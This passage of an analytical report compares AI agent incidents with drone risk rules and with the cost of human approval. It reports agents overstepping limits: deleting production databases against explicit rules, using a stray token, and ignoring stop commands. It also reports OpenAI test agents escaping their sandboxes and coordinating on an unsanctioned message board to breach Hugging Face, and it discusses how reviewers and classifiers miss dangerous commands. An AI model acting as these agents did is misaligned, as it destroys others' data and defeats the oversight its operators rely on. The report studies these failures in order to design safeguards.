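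Amazon blames user error in the form of misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. The region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

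The newspaper reported a second incident, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

Nobody has shown that the December failure spread beyond that one service. The AWS outage two months earlier lasted about as long but disrupted far more, so the length of an outage is a poor guide to how far it spreads.

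Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person making the change by hand, could have caused the same problem. This is correct about reach, since anyone with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, but it doesn't establish how often that would happen. Suppose an engineer with this access would wrongly delete a live environment once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent would do so once in 1,000. Each mistake would do the same damage, but the agent would make ten times as many over the same number of tasks, and fifty times as many if it completed five times as many tasks. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statements include no error rates with or without them.

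If agents and engineers make such mistakes equally often, AWS can reasonably give them the same permissions. If agents make them more often, agents should have narrower permissions than the engineers they work for. Under either account of the outage, a role that couldn't delete the environment would have prevented it, so blame matters less than the publicity suggested.

AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. This can be consistent with the claim of user error, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile, because a company that discovers a gap in its access controls has good reason to close it, whatever tool its staff were using. A more serious concern is that approval is weaker when an agent uses an engineer's permissions. Wang and colleagues argue that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in the approval process along with the engineer's access.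 A rule that requires two people to agree gives less protection if one of them lets an agent decide.

Amazon had a related dispute in March 2026 over outages of its shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was removed before staff met to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool. The tool gave wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, an engineer followed it, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have. The tool didn't need access to live systems, because a person with access acted on its advice.

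### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored on the same volume.

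Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, confirms that the token covered the customer's entire account. Crane complains that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, including tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the website didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

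Even a narrower token of that sort might not have helped. Web domains usually point to the live service, so a token for managing them would probably need access to the production environment, where the database was. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that users authorise through a Railway login.

Railway later recovered all the data, but too late to spare car rental firms a day of disruption. Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took about 30 minutes once engineers began work, according to TechRound. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and he had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct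 the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The token gave access only to PocketOS's account with Railway, not to the rental firms' own systems, so a list of everything it could open would have left out most of the people affected. Credentials show which systems an agent can damage directly, but a company also has to count whoever depends on those systems.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands. Crane calls this a confession. Syed and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it produced its output, so the list is weak evidence about why the agent deleted the volume. But the listed rules are consistent with Cursor's documentation and PocketOS's own settings, so they were probably in place and did not prevent the deletion.

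### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Kiro and the PocketOS agent used existing credentials, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had given them access to. OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got past controls designed to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

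Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. At Hugging Face, the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

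Each agent's permissions let it affect little beyond its own sandbox. An auditor who checked the permissions of all 1,200 agents would have found a small risk in each, but missed the larger risk created by the message board, which linked agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

An agent's credentials are a good measure of its reach only if it can't obtain more of them or gain access without them. That may be a fair assumption for many agents doing office work, but it's unsafe for a model that can find and exploit security flaws. The developer of such a model would have to count everything the model could reach after breaking out, which is very hard to estimate and might include any poorly defended system on the internet.

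OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the breach emerged in the company's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI named its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

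The victim had contained the attack before the operator publicly explained it. Relying on the victim is a poor way to limit harm, because how long an attack lasts then depends on how well the victim can defend itself. A school or a small clinic might have taken far longer to notice an intruder than a technology company did.

Hugging Face, a bystander in Perrow's terms, had no part in OpenAI's test but had to contain the intrusion, work out what had happened and report it to law enforcement. Its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents also accessed the systems of other outside organisations.

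In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Even if that's true, those guardrails didn't help Hugging Face, because the tests ran with reduced safeguards. Developers have a reason to reduce safeguards, since they can't measure how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. But reducing them can make a test more dangerous than ordinary use, so the test needs stronger containment.

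OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security. That is franker than Amazon's account of Kiro. To address both, OpenAI plans to change how it trains and audits its models, tighten network access, confine the agents better and monitor their written reasoning.

The independent evidence is fairly limited. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

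### Evidence from 695 incidents

These cases attracted attention because they were unusual, so they can't show how agents typically fail. Wang and colleagues searched two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After they removed duplicates and cases that didn't fit, 695 incidents remained. They also checked a random 280 of the records the search hadn't returned, and 23 were relevant. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, roughly a quarter of those in the databases.

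Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include voice assistants, companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot, so many of the cases have little to do with credentials or live systems.

The researchers divided the incidents into two bands by how much autonomy the agent had. In the low band (453 incidents), the user took part in each step. In the high band (242 incidents), the agent took the lead while the user delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and almost always agreed on the band. The study also sorted the failures into 12 types, and one incident could involve several. For each of five types, the table shows the percentage of incidents in each band that involved it, calculated from the study's counts.

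| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 38% | 38% |
| Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 25% | 16% |
| The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 1% | 22% |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 4% | 12% |
| Nobody can undo or remedy the result | 5% | 8% |

The autonomy bands differ most in the chance to stop a failure. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a user who takes part in every step can usually object. Since the databases record only what became public, Wang and colleagues compare what happened in each band and draw no conclusions from differences in the counts. At low autonomy, the failure was typically a bad answer that someone could still check or reject. At high autonomy, it was more often a completed action, and it sometimes harmed people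 who had never used the agent. One agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

All 12 types of failure occurred in both the low-autonomy and high-autonomy bands. Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure but not whether a failure occurs. Their data can't support the second claim. If agents failed once in a million tasks at low autonomy and once in a thousand at high autonomy, a large enough collection of incidents would still contain every type in both bands. To compare the rates, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents completed without failing, which incident databases don't record.

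The study also can't show whether human approval works, because the high band combines users who approved an agent's actions with users who only watched. Wang and colleagues used two broad bands because incident reports rarely give enough detail about approval rules and permissions to support finer ones.

The databases miss many incidents. In a small comparison of incidents with "agent" in the title, one database had 20 and the other had 16, with only six in both, for a total of 30. If the databases had been compiled independently, this overlap would suggest about 53 such incidents (20 × 16 ÷ 6), and the two together would contain a little over half of them. The true number is probably higher, since both databases rely on press reports and tend to include the same prominent cases.

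Failures inside companies are even less likely to become public. The Kiro outage did because employees spoke to a newspaper, and Amazon says no customer had asked about it. Few successfully contained failures are reported, so a collection of public incidents makes limits look less effective than they are.

Early reports can also exaggerate the damage. Wang and colleagues cite the deleted PocketOS backups as an example of an action that destroys the means of reversing it, although Railway recovered the data.

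### Limits on what agents can do

Written instructions are probably the weakest limit on an agent. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes, and the PocketOS agent broke a similar rule. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, so it can still take the prohibited action. Nobody reports the occasions when agents obey such rules, so they may obey nearly every time, but that isn't reliable enough for an action that could destroy a business.

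A narrow credential limits what an agent can do, whatever its reason for attempting an action. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens, access only to projects that the user selects, and a fixed set of tools. An agent could still misuse a permitted tool, or find a more powerful token on the user's computer, as the PocketOS agent did, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. Companies also have to remove old credentials from places where agents can read them.

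Restricting an agent's credentials later doesn't delete the data it has already copied. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Restricting credentials also doesn't stop an agent's mistakes from spreading through the work it produces. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a security check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users.

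Caps on spending or speed can keep a mistake small even if nobody foresaw it. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, an attacker tricked a trading agent into sending away about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. An enforced limit of $1,000 a day would have kept the first day's loss below 1% of that. In another, a director at Meta watched an agent delete her email, and the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. If her email service had limited agents to 20 deletions an hour, she would probably have lost no more than 20 messages.

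Such a cap would also slow legitimate work. An agent asked to clear out 10,000 messages would need about three weeks. The cap also has to limit the right quantity. The PocketOS agent sent one command, so a limit on the number of commands would have made no difference. A limit on deleted records or gigabytes would have been more useful. A $100 spending limit wouldn't have stopped the purchase of the eggs.

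An agent can experiment in an isolated copy of a live system without its mistakes affecting the real one, if the isolation holds. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but a token gave it access to the live environment. OpenAI's sandboxes failed against models that could exploit weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure. Isolation may well be adequate for ordinary coding agents but not for those models, so a developer should test a sandbox with the most capable agent that will run in it.

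Backups need isolation too. PocketOS's usual backups were on the same volume as the original data, so the same command deleted both. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Google's coding agent Antigravity erased a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show. Letting an agent edit only a copy would prevent this kind of loss.

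Delayed deletion gives people time to notice an agent's mistake. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them through its website, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface and delayed the deletion of backups as well. This should prevent a repeat of the accident, as long as someone notices within two days. It wouldn't protect against an agent that overwrote the records inside a volume without deleting the volume itself.

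Delaying a deletion leaves time to reverse it, but many actions have no equivalent safeguard. Nobody can reliably recall a published accusation or data sent to a stranger, so approval beforehand is most valuable for actions like these. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is irreversible, a person who reviews only the irreversible ones has two decisions to make a day, while a person who has to review all 2,000 actions will soon stop reading them.

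But something has to identify those two correctly, and the agent is a poor choice. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The service that carries out the action usually has better information. Railway's systems could have determined that the volume held a live database and refused to delete it until a person confirmed through a channel the agent couldn't use.

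## Drone rules that tie permission to the people below

It is hard to list everything an AI agent could damage with a powerful credential. Drones are simpler, because a falling drone can hit only the people underneath it. Aviation authorities have therefore written a rule that bases how much an operator must prove on how many people a crash could hit.

The rule is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Staff from drone companies, including Wing, Zipline and DJI, helped write it. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out version 2.5. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted that version with some changes, and its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the EU text. Regulators in Australia and Canada also use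 SORA.

EU law sorts drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights pose so little risk that they need no approval in advance. "Certified" flights, such as those that carry passengers, face rules much like those for crewed aircraft. SORA covers the "specific" category in between, where the operator needs an authorisation.

JARUS set a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, to match the risk that crewed aircraft pose to people below. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly look out for each other, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

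### From population density to a ground-risk class

Suppose a crashing drone would kill everyone within an area of 100 square metres. That area would contain an average of 0.004 people on farmland with 40 people per square kilometre, and two people in a city centre with 20,000. To stay within an average of one death per million flight hours, the operator could lose control once in 4,000 hours over the farmland, but only once in 2 million hours over the city.

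SORA condenses this kind of calculation into a ground-risk class, which the operator looks up in a table. The operator uses the column that covers both the drone's size and its top speed, and the row for the most crowded part of the area where the drone might fly or fall.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s | Up to 20 m, 120 m/s | Up to 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
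| Controlled area, no outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

Outside controlled areas, each tenfold increase in population density raises the class by one. So does each step up in drone size, because bigger and faster aircraft crash across more ground. Each increase of one in the class therefore means a crash would hit roughly ten times as many people.

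Operators can lower the class by one point for each cut of about 90% in the risk. They can lower it by one or two points if buildings shelter most of the people below, or if they fly only at times or places where fewer people are present. A parachute or another device that softens the impact can also lower it by one or two points, and watching the ground during the flight can lower it by one. If the final class is still above 7, the flight belongs in the certified category.

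### Air risk and the burden of proof

The operator also assigns the flight an air-risk class from a to d, based on how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. Class a means such encounters are extremely rare, as in some parts of northern Sweden. The class depends on the altitude, whether an airport is near, whether controllers manage the airspace, and whether the land below is urban or rural.

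The two classes determine an assurance level from I to VI. A ground-risk class of 2 or less requires level I, class 3 requires level II, and so on up to level VI for class 7. Air-risk class a requires level I, b requires II, c requires IV and d requires VI. The higher of the two levels applies, so a drone in busy airspace needs level VI even above an empty field.

The level sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, such as a trained crew, sound maintenance and a suitable radio link. For low assurance, the operator generally declares that it meets the objective, although the authority may ask for evidence. For medium assurance, the operator submits evidence such as test results. For high assurance, a competent third party verifies the claim. Even an excellent safety measure gets a low rating if the proof is weak.

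The table below applies these steps to the same 3-metre drone over farmland and over a city centre, using the population densities from the earlier example and assumed air-risk classes of b over the farmland and c over the city.

| | Farmland | City centre | City centre, with credit for sheltering and a parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ground-risk class | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Final ground-risk class | 4 | 7 | 5 |
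| Air-risk class | b | c | c |
| Assurance level | III | VI | IV |
| Objectives at high strength | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| Objectives at medium strength | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Objectives at low strength | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Objectives that need no proof | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Over farmland, for example, nobody has to show the authority that the drone's essential parts meet an airworthiness standard. At level VI, the operator must provide high-strength proof that they do. Sheltering and a parachute reduce the city flight to level IV, but a better parachute wouldn't reduce it further, because air-risk class c alone requires level IV.

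No level requires a person to approve each manoeuvre, and JARUS intends the method for every degree of automation. But if the pilot or a nearby observer can see the surrounding sky, this supervision usually lowers the air-risk class by one, though never to class a. As with NERC's classes for automatic protection on power grids, the operator must prove more when the possible harm is larger, but the drone may still act alone.

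### What lies beyond the planned area

Under SORA, the operator also has to plan for a drone that leaves the planned area. Otherwise, an operator could get a low risk class by flying over an empty field next to a city.

The operator surrounds the planned flight area with a contingency zone, where the drone must turn back. If the drone reaches the outer edge of that zone, the crew should start emergency procedures, which may include ending the flight at once. A buffer on the ground surrounds the contingency zone, and a drone that goes too far should come down there. Under the simplest rule, the buffer is as wide as the drone's maximum flying height.

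SORA classes an unplanned emergency termination as a loss of control, even inside the planned area. For robotaxis, by contrast, a stop in a traffic lane can count as a minimal-risk condition. The stricter rule makes sense for drones because a drone that cuts its motors usually falls.

A drone might also fly away, so the operator must check the land it could reach in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum distance of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For the 3-metre drone at 35 metres per second, the distance is 6.3 km. The operator uses the average population density instead of the highest, because a runaway drone could go in any direction. Large outdoor crowds within 1 km count separately.

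These surroundings determine whether the drone needs low, medium or high containment. Suppose the 3-metre drone flies over fields beside an open-air stadium that holds 60,000 people. It needs high containment at assurance level I or II, medium at level III and low from level IV upwards. Operators can therefore use either a more reliable drone or stronger containment. If the crowd could exceed 400,000, even high containment isn't enough below level IV, so the operator must move the flight or meet a higher level.

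JARUS warns authorities to watch for operators who include land they don't intend to use, just to change which land counts as the surroundings. Still, unlike an audit of permissions, the containment step covers escapes like that of OpenAI's agents.

### How reliable the numbers are

The crash risk that SORA assesses is easier to estimate than blackout risk. An analyst can use the drone's size and a population map to estimate how many people a crash would hit, without waiting for deaths. One drone also can't hit more people than fit in its crash area, so rare, enormous disasters don't dominate the average.

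The map may be wrong, though, because census data generally record where people live. EASA acknowledges that maps made from these data may show commercial and industrial areas as unpopulated when they are crowded for part of the day. In *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace*, Oh, Yoon and Kim (2022) compared the risk to residents in part of Seoul with the risk to the people actually present. On the second measure, the areas that were too risky to fly over in the daytime clustered around commercial and business districts.

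Suppose a business district has 800 residents per square kilometre but 30,000 workers during the day. A 3-metre drone would fall into class 6 based on the residential figure and class 7 based on the daytime figure. Before any mitigation, those classes correspond to levels V and VI. EASA allows authorities to require maps that correct such errors.

The size of the map's squares also affects the drone's class. If 1,000 people gather in a square 200 metres wide, the density there is 25,000 people per square kilometre. If the map averages them over an otherwise empty square kilometre, the density is only 1,000, and the class falls from 7 to 6. JARUS recommends 200-metre squares for flights up to about 150 metres high, and kilometre-wide squares for flights up to about 760 metres. Larger squares are reasonable for higher flights because a drone that fails higher up can come down over a wider area,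 but they can hide a small crowd.

SORA 2.5 is still better than its predecessor, which described places in words instead of using population densities. A few months after version 2.5 was released, Australia's regulator, CASA, provided an alternative table in *SORA 2.0 ground risk assessment* (2024) that let operators still using the older version work from population densities too. Cernan, Denele and Markert, in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, call the new version "a huge improvement" but argue that its treatment of density needs one more fix. Two of them work for a consultancy and the third for a drone company, so they know the practical difficulties but also have an interest in easier approvals.

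The estimate of the crash area is deliberately cautious. EASA explains that the model assumes a descending fixed-wing aircraft, which typically hits a larger area than other types. The table may give too high or too low a class for drones with unusual combinations of size and speed, so JARUS lets operators calculate the class for their own aircraft.

The link between the assurance levels and actual failure rates has much weaker support. JARUS describes the levels as "not quantitative" and the safety objectives as the collected experience of many experts. That experience doesn't show that a drone at level VI will lose control only once in 2 million hours, as the city example would require. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would have to fly 100 drones for eight hours a day each for about 20 years without a loss of control, even if it never changed the software.

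SORA also covers only deaths. It leaves out financial loss, disruption to a community and damage to critical infrastructure, although authorities may assess these separately. If a drone hit a substation and blacked out a district, the people without power wouldn't count towards the drone's ground-risk class, even if its owner could easily have foreseen the danger.

### Many drones with one fault

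A drone fleet can meet a target for deaths per flight hour whether its failures are scattered or simultaneous, just as a robotaxi fleet can have the same average number of stalled cars in either case. Suppose a company keeps 1,000 drones in the air. Each loses control once in 10,000 hours on average, and each crash has a one in 200 chance of killing someone. The fleet then averages half a death per million flight hours, which meets the target even if a shared fault causes every crash, making all 1,000 drones fall at once and kill about five people.

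The target also lets total deaths grow with the fleet. An operator whose 1,000 drones each fly ten hours a day would log 3.65 million flight hours a year and could meet the target with three deaths every year.

JARUS doesn't include shared faults in its scoring, and its ground-risk table classifies a single aircraft. Where several drones fly relative to each other, as in a light show, JARUS recommends that the operator examine "common mode failures" and adapt the method in consultation with the authority, but it gives no formula for doing so. It has also left collisions between two drones for a future version, and for now expects operators to keep their own drones apart.

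Some of the 17 objectives address shared dependencies. One concerns outside services that support the flight, and operators must meet it at high strength from level IV up. This should make a shared service less likely to fail, but it doesn't limit how many drones rely on that service.

EASA has narrowed a JARUS rule for light drones. Under the JARUS text, any drone that weighs 250 grams or less and flies no faster than 25 metres per second gets ground-risk class 1, regardless of how many people are below. The EU version applies this only to "a single" drone that isn't over a crowd. Without that change, an operator could have argued that each of 500 light drones in a show was nearly harmless, even though all of them might fall on the same audience.

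An authority could go further and treat 100 drones with a shared control system as one aircraft with 100 times the crash area. This would raise their ground-risk class by two, so a 1-metre delivery drone over a suburb would move from class 5 to class 7, and its required level would rise from IV to VI. This would be expensive for delivery companies, so the rule should probably exempt them from the increase if they prove that no single fault can bring down more than a few drones.

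### The American proposal

The United States is considering rules that would directly limit the size of some fleets. The existing rules, Part 107, require most commercial drones to stay within their operator's sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights out of the operator's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the proposal as a shift away from a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions".

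Like SORA, the proposal ties restrictions to the number of people below. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight*, the proposal would sort areas into categories by population density, each with its own restrictions, and ban these flights over open-air gatherings.

Population density would also affect which aircraft has to give way. Drones would generally have priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists the exceptions, which include busy controlled airspace, aircraft taking off or landing, and Category 5 areas, the most densely populated. The Category 5 exception makes sense because a collision there could drop two aircraft on the people below. But many commenters objected that changing priorities from place to place would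 confuse pilots. More than half of the original comments concerned the right-of-way rules, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

The proposal offers two kinds of approval, a permit and a more demanding certificate. A delivery company with a permit could have at most 100 active drones, while one that sprays crops or surveys land could have 25. A larger fleet would require a certificate, which brings closer oversight. Unlike SORA's scoring, the caps limit how many drones one company's mistake can bring down. But if ten companies with 100 drones each used the same faulty software, all 1,000 could fail together.

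The proposal deals with part of this problem by regulating shared suppliers as well as operators. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the industry association AUVSI, notes that a companion set of rules, Part 146, would certify companies that provide automated data services to drones. These services include traffic management, which many operators might depend on at once.

The rules were not yet final in early December 2026. A presidential order had set a deadline of 1 February, and Congress one of 7 December. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July, and that the Government Accountability Office had found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

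The final text was not yet public when the FAA submitted it for review (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, has said that it will closely resemble the published proposal (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). In January 2026, the FAA invited further comments on right of way and on how aircraft detect each other, but not on the fleet limits, so the provisions on right of way and detection are probably the most likely to change.

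## Setting autonomy by reach: the proposed rules and the objections

The international drone rules require more proof from operators when a crash could hit more people, but they still let the drone act on its own. A simpler rule would require a person to approve any decision whose failure could spread beyond a set limit. Whether that is sensible depends on how burdensome approval is and how many errors it prevents.

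### When approval is worth its cost

Suppose each approval costs c, the system errs with probability p, the reviewer catches a share q of its errors, and an uncaught error costs L. Without a reviewer, the expected loss per decision is p·L. The reviewer prevents p·q·L of that, so approval pays when:

p·q·L > c

If the system errs once in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and each review costs $5, then requiring approval saves money when an error would cost more than about $7,100 ($5 ÷ 0.0007).

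Reach matters because L is roughly the number of people affected times the harm to each. If an error costs each affected customer $10, approval is worth its cost once a single error could affect more than about 700 customers. At $1,000 each, eight customers are enough. Reliability matters just as much. If a system errs only once in 100,000 decisions, the threshold at $10 each rises to about 71,000 customers.

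The inequality leaves out the cost of good actions that reviewers wrongly reject and the harm that waiting for an answer can do. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of good actions and each block costs $100, the threshold rises to about $8,600. On a power grid, the harm from waiting can exceed all the other costs combined.

Companies also have a reason to set L too low, because they pay for the reviews while outsiders bear part of the harm. Suppose an error costs the company $2,000 and everyone else $20,000. With the same error and catch rates, a $5 review prevents about $15 of harm on average but saves the company only $1.40, so a company that considered only its own losses would skip it.

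Even a company that counted everyone's losses might underestimate L, because rare disasters can account for most of the average loss and may not appear in its records.

### How many errors reviewers catch

A catch rate of 70% is probably too optimistic for routine approvals. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains part of the problem. Companies automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. The checker's skill declines because they get little practice. They also have to watch for rare faults, which people can't do attentively for long. If the machine weighs more information than the checker can, the checker can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

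Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The table shows how these rates would change the threshold if the system still errs once in 1,000 decisions and each review costs $5.

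| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Approval pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 70% | $7,100 |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% | $29,000 |
| All testers | 13.6% | $37,000 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | $100,000 |

Anthropic also tested "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) replaces most of the prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was about to make this mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and engineers might be more careful with their own company's database. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and people would probably do worse with subtle errors.

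The two checks also tended to miss the same commands. The classifier let 116 through, and people caught only six of those. If their mistakes had been independent, people would have caught about 16. Putting such a reviewer behind the classifier would therefore prevent only another 0.6% of the errors, and a $5 review would pay for itself only if an error cost more than about $880,000. Some errors cost that much, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

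Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

People can miss an agent's errors even when they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee side effects, and that current interfaces don't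 support this.

Better displays may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly improved. The added confidence could do harm if it leads people to check less.

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of requests reached a limit, then lost two percentage points of accuracy with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a limit of 25 requests, sending all the actions for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, because the reviewer gave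 less attention to harmless actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue. Anthropic's data support the assumption that accuracy declines, but its testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

However, the inequality understates the value of approval when a system repeats the same mistake. Suppose a faulty agent is about to delete 1,000 customer accounts and must ask before each deletion. If the reviewer has a 13.6% chance of noticing the error each time, independent of the other times, about six deletions go through on average before the reviewer refuses one and investigates. So a reviewer who would probably miss any single error could still prevent more than 99% of the damage. The benefit shrinks if the reviewer keeps missing the error for the same reason, and disappears if one command deletes all 1,000 accounts.

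People may also review plans more critically than single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect preferences about the work rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that users read the plans.

### What existing schemes count

Several industries already have rules with requirements that depend on how much harm a failure could do. Many of these rules assess one machine at a time, so they can miss a fault that a whole fleet shares.

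Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, analysts rate each hazard on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how rigorously the manufacturer must design and test the system. The most demanding level, D, applies only if all three ratings are the worst possible. Removing the driver usually worsens the controllability rating, so the standard then requires more rigorous design and testing. But analysts must ignore how many vehicles have the system when they rate exposure, so a braking fault gets the same rating whether it is in ten cars or a million.

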